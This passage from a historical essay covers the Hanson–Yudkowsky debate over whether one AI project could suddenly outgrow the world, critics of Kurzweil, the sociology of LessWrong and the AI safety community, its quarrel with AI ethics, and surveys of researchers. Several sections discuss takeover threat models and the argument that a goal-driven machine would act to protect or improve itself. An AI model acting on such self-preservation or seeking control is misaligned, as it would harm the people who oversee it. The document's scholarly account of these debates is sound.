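Comments sometimes changed the posts. On November 16 Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and asked readers what he had missed. Yudkowsky complained in the comments that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean dominant, though a dominant mind could be kind. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. Such exchanges had been slower in 1998, when Hanson waited days for Vinge to say what he meant by a singularity.

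Readers without posting rights also made serious arguments. A reader called Russell defended Moore's law as a forecasting tool in a comment on *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky's post on when to trust past trends. He wrote that people who had bet on computers improving faster or slower than the trend had done badly, while those who followed the graph had done well. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to resolve this disagreement systematically.

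The book leaves out most of these readers' comments. After each post, its editors printed the comments by Hanson, Yudkowsky and their guest writers, and linked to the rest. Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book and included Hanson's posts in full, but presented an open discussion as a debate between a few named men.

The two debated again in June 2011, before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The question was whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both men lost votes, and a listener reported that more people had become undecided. Hanson put "won" in quotation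 marks and said that contrarians usually win such events.

### Who was right

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) introduced the 730-page book on his blog. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, agreed with him on Econlib (2013) that superintelligence would come gradually if it came, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Vinge had met the same doubt in the 1990s, and the main debaters again spent little time on it because they did not share it. The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, thought a reasonable estimate of the probability of human-level AI could lie anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. He argued that nobody understood human thought well enough to justify an estimate of 1 percent. Progress since then has favoured Nielsen's view over Caplan's.

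In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's side predictions with what had happened in the fifteen years since their debate. The table lists the five verdicts its author considered fairly clear.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would emulated brains come before other AI? | Probably not | Probably | Yudkowsky |
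| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend on much more computing power? | Not mainly | Yes | Hanson |

The author gave Hanson a slight overall advantage. Yudkowsky's clearest mistake concerned computing power. He had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996. But the rapid progress in AI after 2012 began when researchers ran neural networks on powerful graphics chips, and for years the computing power used in the largest projects doubled about every six months.

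Readers disputed several of the verdicts. One objected that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would share little. Another pointed out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so the desktop estimate was not as wrong as it looked. Hanson also made a bad mistake, worse than the table shows. He expected machines to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc.

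Each man was half right on the central question of insights or content. Modern AI does depend on an enormous store of human knowledge, as Hanson said it would. But a fairly simple and general learning method absorbs that knowledge without anyone entering it by hand, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. None of the five questions settles whether one project could suddenly outgrow the world. A machine that improved itself unaided would be a much better test than the years in which human researchers made the improvements.

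Yudkowsky has said that later events fit his views better than Hanson's, but he has also conceded that AI became capable much faster and earlier than in the picture he defended in 2008. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more basic criticism in *3rd discussion*, notes from a later exchange with Yudkowsky. Ngo said Yudkowsky had relied on one very powerful abstraction, self-improvement, without allowing for how messy it would become in practice, and so had expected a sudden jump that left people little time to learn and prepare.

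Hanson concluded from his side of the argument that it was too early to put much effort into the risk, because people would understand it better later (interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). In *Foom update* (2022), he added that nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully planned how to control cars. Waiting is good advice if trouble develops slowly, which is the point in dispute. If Yudkowsky is right about the speed, the first clear example might arrive too late to learn from.

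Hanson restated his doubts in a 2023 essay, which readers discussed under *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argued that a sudden takeover would need an advance that was unusually large, improved almost every kind of ability, and stayed secret within one project. Each of these features is rare, he wrote, and the combination is rarer still. A reader replied that the first two go together, since a machine able to improve itself would probably advance both suddenly and broadly. If each feature has an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three is one in a thousand, but it rises to one in a hundred if the first two always occur together.

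The old debate reached a new audience in 2023. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists several interviews on AI risk from April and May of that year, including a podcast called "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". The political writer Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he came across the exchange about fifteen years after it began and could still read all of it. In 2024 the podcaster Liron Shapira debated Hanson, hoping to produce the authoritative sequel. He reported in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* that Yudkowsky seemed to have given up on debating Hanson again.

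### A biologist against Kurzweil

Bloggers outside this circle mostly argued with Ray Kurzweil, who was much better known. According to an August 2010 news report, Kurzweil predicted in a talk at the Singularity Summit conference that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied with a furious post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, in which he compared Kurzweil to the alternative-medicine writer Deepak Chopra. The technology site Gizmodo republished the post.

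Kurzweil started from the size of the human genome, which has about three billion letters and would take up roughly 750 million bytes on a computer. Because much of it is repetitive, he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, half of them concerned with the brain. He compared the brain's half to a million lines of computer code. Myers objected that the genome is not a plan of the brain. It codes for molecular parts, and a brain grows out of many interactions among those parts, between cells and with the environment, most of which nobody yet understood.

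*Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010) reproduces part of Kurzweil's reply. Kurzweil said he had never proposed working out the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to answer people who claimed that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also corrected the date, saying he had given two decades. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that he had never objected to the timescale, and that Kurzweil had given no reason for any particular date beyond a general appeal to exponential growth.

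Kurzweil's correction was fair, and the size of the genome suggests that it does not specify every connection in the brain separately. But a short set of instructions can take a very long time to understand, so the calculation cannot be used to predict a date. Kurzweil never really answered that objection. Neither man's argument settled when machines would become intelligent, because engineers could succeed without copying the brain, as they largely have.

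PZ Myers's attack on Ray Kurzweil drew more comments on the technology forum Slashdot than Kurzweil's response did. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) received 830 comments, and *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* received 238. One comment compared the singularity to the Christian fundamentalist idea of the rapture.

### Stross's three arguments

Charles Stross had written a novel about the singularity, *Accelerando*, and was tired of readers who assumed he believed in it. In June 2011 he published "Three arguments against the singularity" on his blog. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted his forecast that there would be no explosion, fast or slow, and that people would live among "increasingly solicitous machines" that sensed and served their needs.

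Stross first argued that nobody has much reason to build a machine with a will of its own. In the passage that CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces, he imagined an AI that treats its owner's needs as its own and would be no more likely to improve itself for its own ends than a person's right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. Second, he argued that copying human minds into computers would provoke fiercer religious conflict than abortion has, because it would contradict belief in an immortal soul. Third, he dismissed as untestable the idea that people already live in a computer simulation. His critics mostly didn't contest this point, since a singularity does not depend on that idea.

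Stross received many replies. Readers from the rationalist community, which had grown up around Overcoming Bias and its offshoot LessWrong, pointed out that to protect or improve itself, a machine needs only a goal that doing so would help it achieve, not a sense of self. Another reader argued that a robot able to mend a flat, drive a car and recognise a heart attack would already have most of the abilities that Stross thought nobody would want to build. On religion, critics answered that a secular country could develop the technology whatever believers elsewhere thought.

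The reply about goals is strong, and Stross's comparison with a hand does not answer it, because a hand pursues no goals. He was more perceptive about what customers would want, since hundreds of millions of people now use machines designed to be helpful, much as he described. But he did not foresee that companies would try to make those machines as generally intelligent as possible. The novelist Naam, who first published his argument on Stross's blog, made a similar mistake in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* when he wrote that nobody had much incentive to work on human-level AI.

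### Who would own the machines

In an aside that Hanson quoted in *Stross on Singularity*, Stross wrote that economic libertarianism, if anyone acted on it, would end in failure or a "hellishly unpleasant state of post-industrial feudalism". Hanson's 2008 forecast shows why a critic on the left might worry. If machines took over every task, Hanson wrote, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, while the wealth of those who owned land or businesses that supplied the machines would grow about as fast as the economy. He reassured readers that even a small part of this wealth would support a person in comfort. That helps people who own something or whose government taxes the owners on their behalf, but someone with no property and no vote would have to hope for charity.

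Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the San Francisco Art Institute and at Berkeley, made inequality central to his criticism. On his blog, Amor Mundi, he argued that technology has no single direction and that political struggle decides who gets its benefits and who bears its burdens and risks. In his view, transhumanists hid that struggle by describing the future as inevitable. He also thought they flattered wealthy people, who already had the most influence over research, by promising superintelligence and endless life.

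Carrico's criticism applies well to Hanson's growth curves, which show the same 60-fold speed-up no matter who owns the result. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, because a machine that could outgrow the world would endanger people of every class, and because pointing out who profits from a belief does not show that it is false.

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly debated whether one AI or many would end up with the power, and gave much less attention to which people would own the AIs. Hanson came close to the question of ownership when he listed, as one factor, that firms with large shares in one another have less to fear from another's victory. The same reasoning would apply to a public that held shares in all of them. In 2011 a reader of the Jane Street debate argued that technology already helps the powerful keep their wealth, and cited Google and Facebook. Other readers mainly disputed whether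 those companies counted as first movers. Transhumanists with left-wing sympathies were more receptive. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and James Hughes had founded, published a reply to Stross that called for putting people back into the picture.

Moral capacity also came up, again mainly outside the circle. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that where Kurzweil saw steady progress, he saw a few fragile victories against a background of "malice, stupidity, and greed". He feared that people would ruin the planet before they could build any such machine. The record of past growth cannot refute this fear, because only a civilisation that had not destroyed itself could compile one.

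### Nobody to settle the facts

The blog served Hanson and Yudkowsky better than the mailing list had. They had months instead of two weeks, they could correct each other's wording, and each had to state his assumptions clearly enough for the other to attack. Their exchange was far more courteous than the one between Myers and Kurzweil, who were writing mainly for their own supporters. But long posts favour people with a lot of time. One reader said the debate took at least 20 hours to finish.

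Few of the participants worked on machine learning. Hanson had spent nine years as a computer researcher before turning to economics, and Yudkowsky was self-taught. Of their guest writers, James Miller was an economist and Carl Shulman studied the risks of future technology. By 2008, programs that learned from data had outperformed hand-written rules in speech recognition and translation. A specialist could have used this evidence against Cyc, and against the idea that progress would come mainly from clever programming. Including more specialists might not have improved the forecasts of dates, since few specialists expected what neural networks achieved after 2012.

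No one had the job of deciding when a point was settled. In the dispute over the brain, Steven Novella, a neurologist who also blogged, came closest to filling that role with *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between the two men. He thought Kurzweil was broadly right about the pace of technology but chose favourable examples, and that the brain kept revealing new layers of complexity as scientists learned more about it. An edited magazine could be more systematic. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reviewed his old predictions, including one from 2005 that computers would disappear into clothing by 2010, and found many of them less impressive on close inspection.

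Yudkowsky's conclusions spread much further than the objections to them. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the book's argument to mailing lists, white papers and the two group blogs, mostly from 2005 to 2008. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his Overcoming Bias posts to start LessWrong, where any registered reader could soon publish too.

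## LessWrong and the AI safety community: who is in and who is out

From 2009, readers of LessWrong could publish posts and vote on which ones deserved attention. Many later worked for, led or funded organisations that try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. They form a large part of what people now call the AI safety community. Its critics complain that a small, self-selected circle has gained great influence over how companies and governments think about AI.

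### Karma and the front page

Readers vote each post or comment up or down. The total affects how prominently the site displays it and counts toward the author's "karma", a running score. Votes from members with more karma count for more. On comments, readers can vote separately on quality and on whether they agree, so they can reward a good argument for a view they reject.

If an established member's vote counts six times as much as a newcomer's, four established members can outvote twenty newcomers by 24 to 20. This weighting protects the site from a crowd that arrives through a hostile link. But members earn karma by writing what other members like, so the system gives extra voting weight to people whose tastes already prevail.

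Moderators choose which posts may appear on the front page and normally keep news about the community off it. Every year, members vote on which older posts have held up best, and the site features the top fifty or so.

Most of the writing on LessWrong comes from a minority of its users. In the site's 2023 user census, 42 percent of those who described how they used the site had never posted or commented, and 24 percent had written at least one front-page post. Among the 418 people who reported their karma, the average was 935, but half had 20 or less.

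Registering is quick, but moderators check newcomers' first contributions and reject those they think fall short. In April 2023, when ChatGPT and news coverage of AI risk were bringing in many new people, the moderators announced a stricter standard. They list rejected posts publicly, so outsiders can judge whether they reject arguments because they are bad or only because they are unwelcome.

The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective site that specialises in alignment, the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values. Anyone can read it, but prospective members must first win "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor with many journal articles may therefore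 have to build a reputation on a website first, and some prefer not to. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, warned LessWrong's users that established researchers often take them for confident beginners.

### From reader to researcher or donor

Yudkowsky's most successful recruiting tool was his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In the 2024 census, 22 percent of respondents said they had found LessWrong through it, more than through any other route. Transformer reports that many prominent alignment researchers credit his writing, including the novel, with drawing them into the field.

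People who want to work on AI safety can apply to a training programme such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Trainees can go on to work at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, or at AI companies.

Much of the money comes from effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their time and donations. Some choose well-paid careers to give more away. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 15 percent named this as their main career strategy, up from 10 percent two years earlier. The largest funders are far richer than these donors. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer,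 which disclosed this in its article on the field's insularity.

Personal ties connect the organisations that evaluate, fund and regulate AI. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of new AI models, has hired people from AI companies, from the funder Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service. METR began as a project of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI. These ties make it harder for evaluators, funders and regulators to prove their independence, though they don't show that anyone behaved badly.

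Alex Altair, an independent researcher, explained the appeal of such ties to Transformer when he was vetting applicants for a new team. He said a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet", whereas he can message somebody he knows. This saves each employer time, but if every employer does it, capable people who have never met anyone in Berkeley or London will keep losing to people who have.

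LessWrong and the AI safety community partly overlap. Only 15 percent of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 census worked or studied mainly in AI, and in 2023 more respondents said they were not effective altruists than said they were.

### What the censuses found

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves since 2009, the site's first year, when the census drew 166 responses. Responses peaked at 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020 and rose to 558 in 2023. The table compares the three most recent censuses that have published results with the 2024 survey of effective altruists.

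| | LessWrong 2022 | LessWrong 2023 | LessWrong 2024 | Effective altruists 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 186 | 558 | 279 | 2,078 |
| Average age | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Men | 83% | 76% | 81% | 68.8% |
| White | 83% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The LessWrong figures for race exclude Hispanic people who identified as white. About half of LessWrong's respondents in each year lived in the United States. In 2024, 36 percent called themselves liberals, 28 percent libertarians and 5 percent conservatives. The effective altruists leaned further left, with 70 percent on the left or centre-left and 7 percent libertarian. In the Extropians' 2002 poll, most respondents were libertarians or anarchists. Political views had changed much more since then than the ratio of men to women.

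These people have unusual educations and jobs, whether they are libertarian or liberal. Half of the LessWrong respondents in 2024 worked or studied in computing, and about 30 percent of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

### Why the samples are hard to compare

All these figures come from self-selected respondents. In a community that is 75 percent male, a survey answered by 6 percent of the men and 3 percent of the women would show 86 percent men, and nobody could detect the error from the answers alone.

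Keen members are especially likely to answer LessWrong's census. In 2022, 22 people said they had organised meetups, but only 19 said they attended them regularly. The census organiser suspected that this reflected who had taken the census, and admitted in *2022 Survey Results* to having no way to prove that only LessWrong users had answered. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the early censuses, had the same problem. He acknowledged in *2011 Survey Results* that he could show only that 519 of the 1,090 respondents posted on the site, because 165 had no karma and another 406 skipped the question about it.

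The number of survey responses is also a poor guide to the size of the community. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of past polls, lists the 2016 census, which drew a record number of responses, as a survey of the "diaspora", meaning people who had moved to other blogs and forums as well as those who stayed. The organiser of the 2024 census blamed its low turnout partly on a busy December that left less time for publicity.

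Publicity may explain some of the apparent ageing too. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of people who had taken an earlier census fell from 166 to 140, while the number of first-timers fell from 349 to 119. Losing so many first-timers would raise the average age even if the community had not aged. The call for responses to the next census, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), welcomed people who were only "rationalist adjacent", partly to serve as a comparison group. Including them is useful for research but makes the boundary of the community even less clear.

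Following the same people from one survey to the next can solve part of the problem. The share of effective altruists who placed themselves on the left fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suspected that left-wingers had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team traced 228 people who were on the left in 2022 and answered the political question again. Of these, 61 had moved to the centre-left, while only 7 of 292 people had moved in the opposite direction. Left-wingers were barely more likely than others to drop out of the data. Changes of mind therefore explain the trend better than departures do, at least among the roughly one quarter of respondents the team could trace.

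Comparisons with the general public raise further problems. Alexander's present blog, Astral Codex Ten, shares many readers with LessWrong, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports answers from 5,975 of the blog's readers. The organiser of the LessWrong census compared these answers with the General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of American adults. The blog's readers were much younger than the American average of 50 and far more likely to be male. More of them were students and fewer were retired. They were single or married at almost the same rates as Americans overall.

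The General Social Survey had asked about AI taking over many jobs, while the blog had asked about existential risk. This difference explains why the comparison also seemed to show, surprisingly, that the blog's readers worried less about AI than the public did. A chart that labeled both results "AI worry" would have led readers to the wrong conclusion.

Still, self-selection can't explain the whole imbalance. If half of LessWrong's users were men, they would have to be more than four times as likely as other users to answer a census for 81 percent of respondents to be male. The surveys are good evidence that the community is mostly young, male and white, but weak evidence of changes of a few points from one year to the next.

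### An "epistemic community"

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community came to share its beliefs. They argued that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future, had merged into one "epistemic community". They used the term for a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, whose institutions help sustain both.

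Ahmed had noticed this tight-knit group at academic and industry events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix in the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the study began in 2022 because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange collapsed that November. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023, but the community became more influential instead.

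Their method was ethnographic, meaning that they observed the community's practices and tried to work out what held them together. They examined four sites:

- **Web forums and career advice**, where newcomers learn the community's ideas and hear which jobs would do the most good.
- **AI forecasting**, in which members put dates and probabilities on future developments.
- **AI safety research**, much of which circulates on the forums.
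- **Prize competitions**, which pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community has chosen.

The sites reinforce one another. A student reads on a forum that dangerous AI may be near, and sees forecasts that make the claim look precise. Career advisers recommend safety research, a funder who trusts the same forecasts pays for it, and the next student reads the resulting papers on the forum. Everyone involved may be sincere, but someone who sees the same estimate in a forecast, a paper and a grant announcement may count it as three pieces of evidence when there is only one.

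Ahmed and colleagues concluded that community members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensured them a continuing voice in the global debate. They argued that anyone evaluating the community's claims needs to understand the culture that connects those claims to moral convictions.

Ahmed's most specific complaint was about disclosure. When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett, the neuroscientist who had tested how an antidepressant affects moral judgement, asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as people now expect of tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had found the opposite, including forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Some computer science professors used the fund's money to buy themselves out of teaching without looking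 into its philosophy.

The study is convincing about how the community reproduces itself, but it cannot show that the community is wrong. Climate scientists also share training, funders, conferences and moral concern about their subject, and they are right that the planet is warming. They have decades of measurements that outsiders can check. AI safety researchers have some evidence of this kind, from experiments on existing models, but much less about the superhuman systems that worry them most.

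### Replies from inside

The study got little response on LessWrong at first. A member posted its abstract and introduction, and the post received three comments. One commenter had trouble finding the main point, and the other comments were about who had written the paper and how abstracts are formatted.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the criticism further. It accepts that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has outsized influence on policy. It proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. These rules, which nobody has to adopt, would help outsiders catch false claims but would have less effect on which questions researchers choose to study.

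In *aog's shortform*, the LessWrong user aog disputed the picture of a single community and described several "intellectual scenes" with different aims. One, around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects disaster and wants to pause or stop AI development. Another, around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques for the kind of AI that companies already build. These groups disagree about the most important decision in the field, so the idea of one community can mislead a politician who wants to know what it recommends. But they share much of their history, vocabulary and funding, which Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain.

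Other insiders have made this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When the experts were asked what big mistakes their community had made, common answers included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument. After the Transformer article appeared, a reader who runs an AI safety programme told the publication that the field put too much emphasis on making fast "progress".

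People who criticize the community from within can suffer for it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, published a paper in 2021 arguing that the field lacked a rigorous method. Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that colleagues had argued about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. When a community depends on a few donors, people can be nervous about dissenting even if nobody forbids it.

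### The quarrel with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems do now. Hiring software has discriminated against women and racial minorities, and governments have used faulty automated systems to decide who gets welfare. Companies pay workers very little to label data for AI, and some of that data is disturbing. Many of these researchers think talk of human extinction is a distraction that benefits the companies responsible for these harms.

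Their case rests partly on who is harmed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, observed that a warning about extinction treats humanity as a single victim, while present harms fall mainly on people who already have little power. Wang cited Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, who spoke in Britain in November 2023 about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "Is that not existential for her?"

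The two ideas of safety can conflict in practice. Wang compared a California bill, SB 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and enormous financial damage, with a White House blueprint that covered discrimination and bias. A model that unfairly rejects women's job applications could satisfy the bill, while one that treats every applicant fairly could satisfy the blueprint and still help somebody build a weapon.

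Another argument, which Ahmed made to Hendrix, is that lawmakers have little time and should spend it on problems with solutions they can test. She doubted the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons, because instructions had been online since the early internet and anyone making a weapon would still need physical materials. She is right about the materials, but an AI that can answer questions and find the mistake in a failed experiment helps much more than a document does.

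Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, criticises its aims. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the word TESCREAL for a group of ideologies including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism and effective altruism. They trace the leading AI companies to these ideologies. In Torres's account, the movement defines existential risk so broadly that failing to become posthuman would count as a catastrophe. It also would not call it extinction if posthumans replaced our species. People who take "preventing extinction" to mean that their own families would survive may not realise this.

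Torres's history is partly right. Yudkowsky did set out to build a superhuman machine, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has credited him with interesting many people in the idea. Torres also suggested that hardly anyone would be discussing human-level AI without these ideologies, but Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned about machines escaping human control in 1960, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, both long before the movement existed. People can also fear being killed by a machine without wanting a posthuman future.

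The case for putting extinction first depends only on ordinary moral beliefs. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, without counting anyone not yet born. People can correct a biased hiring program and compensate its victims, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. If the necessary research takes ten years, it has to begin before any disaster has provided evidence of the danger. Poor and marginalised people would die with everyone else, and would probably have had the least say in whether to take the risk.

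The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand probability, which nobody can measure. With stakes so large, a small invented number can justify almost any priority. Critics are entitled to ask where it came from, especially if the people who produced it share friends and funders. But uncertainty about the number is not a reason to set it at zero. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that the future of AI would be "much more mundane", and his colleague Jenna Burrell recommended building tools for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease. Companies have since built general-purpose systems instead, and these have improved much faster than that advice assumed.

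The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to global catastrophes, and should judge each project on its merits. That would end the dispute over the name "AI safety", but people would still have to decide how to divide the money.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

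Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, and others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. All groups worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

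This is strong evidence about what the public feels after reading a headline, but little evidence about legislators and donors, who have fixed time or money to divide. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked for such trade-offs in new policies, internet searches, the online followings of AI ethics advocates and the fundraising of organisations that work on present harms. He found no sign that these had suffered as extinction became a popular topic. However, every kind of interest in AI was rising sharply at the time, so ethics might have gained even more without the competition.

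Government decisions also suggest that debate over catastrophe does not prevent action on other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biological weapons. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047 but signed a series of other AI bills, including several the legislature had passed against deepfakes, the kind of abuse that Harris described.

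The critics have better evidence about access to policymakers. Metcalf said that non-profits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress. A congressional office has room for only a few advisers, so a subsidised one may well displace someone with different priorities. Much of the research money, however, comes from donors who give because they fear extinction. If they stopped funding this research, most of the money would probably go to other causes rather than to the study of biased algorithms.

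### Separate places to publish

AI safety researchers often publish on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, preprint servers and company websites, partly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger collected other reasons from researchers outside universities, who said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write academic papers, and that they were too busy.

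Peer review in computer science has serious faults, and some overworked reviewers now have chatbots do it for them, but avoiding it also has drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with the academic literature. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists eager to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior.

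AI ethics researchers rely more on academic journals and conferences, particularly the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, but they have had trouble getting published. Burrell and Metcalf, who edited the First Monday special issue in which the Ahmed study appeared, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about the computing community or should not discuss power, so the editors had the contributors review one another's work. This got unwelcome ideas into print. It also left the issue, which included a study of another group's insularity, open to a similar criticism, because authors who share a grievance are unlikely to be one another's toughest critics.

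Some critics have withdrawn further. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its writers felt so alienated from computational AI research that they looked for "intellectually safe" company elsewhere. They found it in a group based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where they discussed Gebru and Torres's paper. They valued the slower conversation and the freedom to question a work's assumptions, much the same qualities that LessWrong's members praise in their own site.

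Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), analysed more than 6,000 papers from major AI conferences and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A small number of papers accounted for most of the links between the two fields. A few researchers work in both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed experts in both fields, was written by academics in computing and information science, three of whom also took part in technical AI safety.

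## What AI researchers and the public say in surveys

AI safety and AI ethics are small fields, and most AI researchers work in neither. Surveys are the main way to find out what these other researchers think, and opinion polls are the main way to find out what the public thinks. The results can look contradictory. Depending on the question, the share of researchers who seem to fear human extinction ranges from almost none to nearly half, and a large majority of Americans seem to fear it.

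### Four thousand researchers

A team at University College London (UCL) ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team explained that nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so it made one. It collected 43,325 AI papers that had appeared in an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, a response rate of 7.6 percent, and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about one for every 23 people invited.

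The respondents worked in 92 countries, though a quarter were in the United States and the survey was only in English. Men made up 81 percent of respondents. Universities and research organisations employed 77 percent, so the sample included far fewer people from the companies that build the most advanced models. The answers were nearly two years old when the team published them in March 2026, and AI had become far more capable in the meantime.

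The team's main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The researchers tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and read them all instead. They created 51 categories and put each answer into up to three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
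| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

About 126 people named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative dangers. Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain such a low number. If the true share were 10 percent, people worried about existential risk would have to be less than a third as likely to respond as everyone else.

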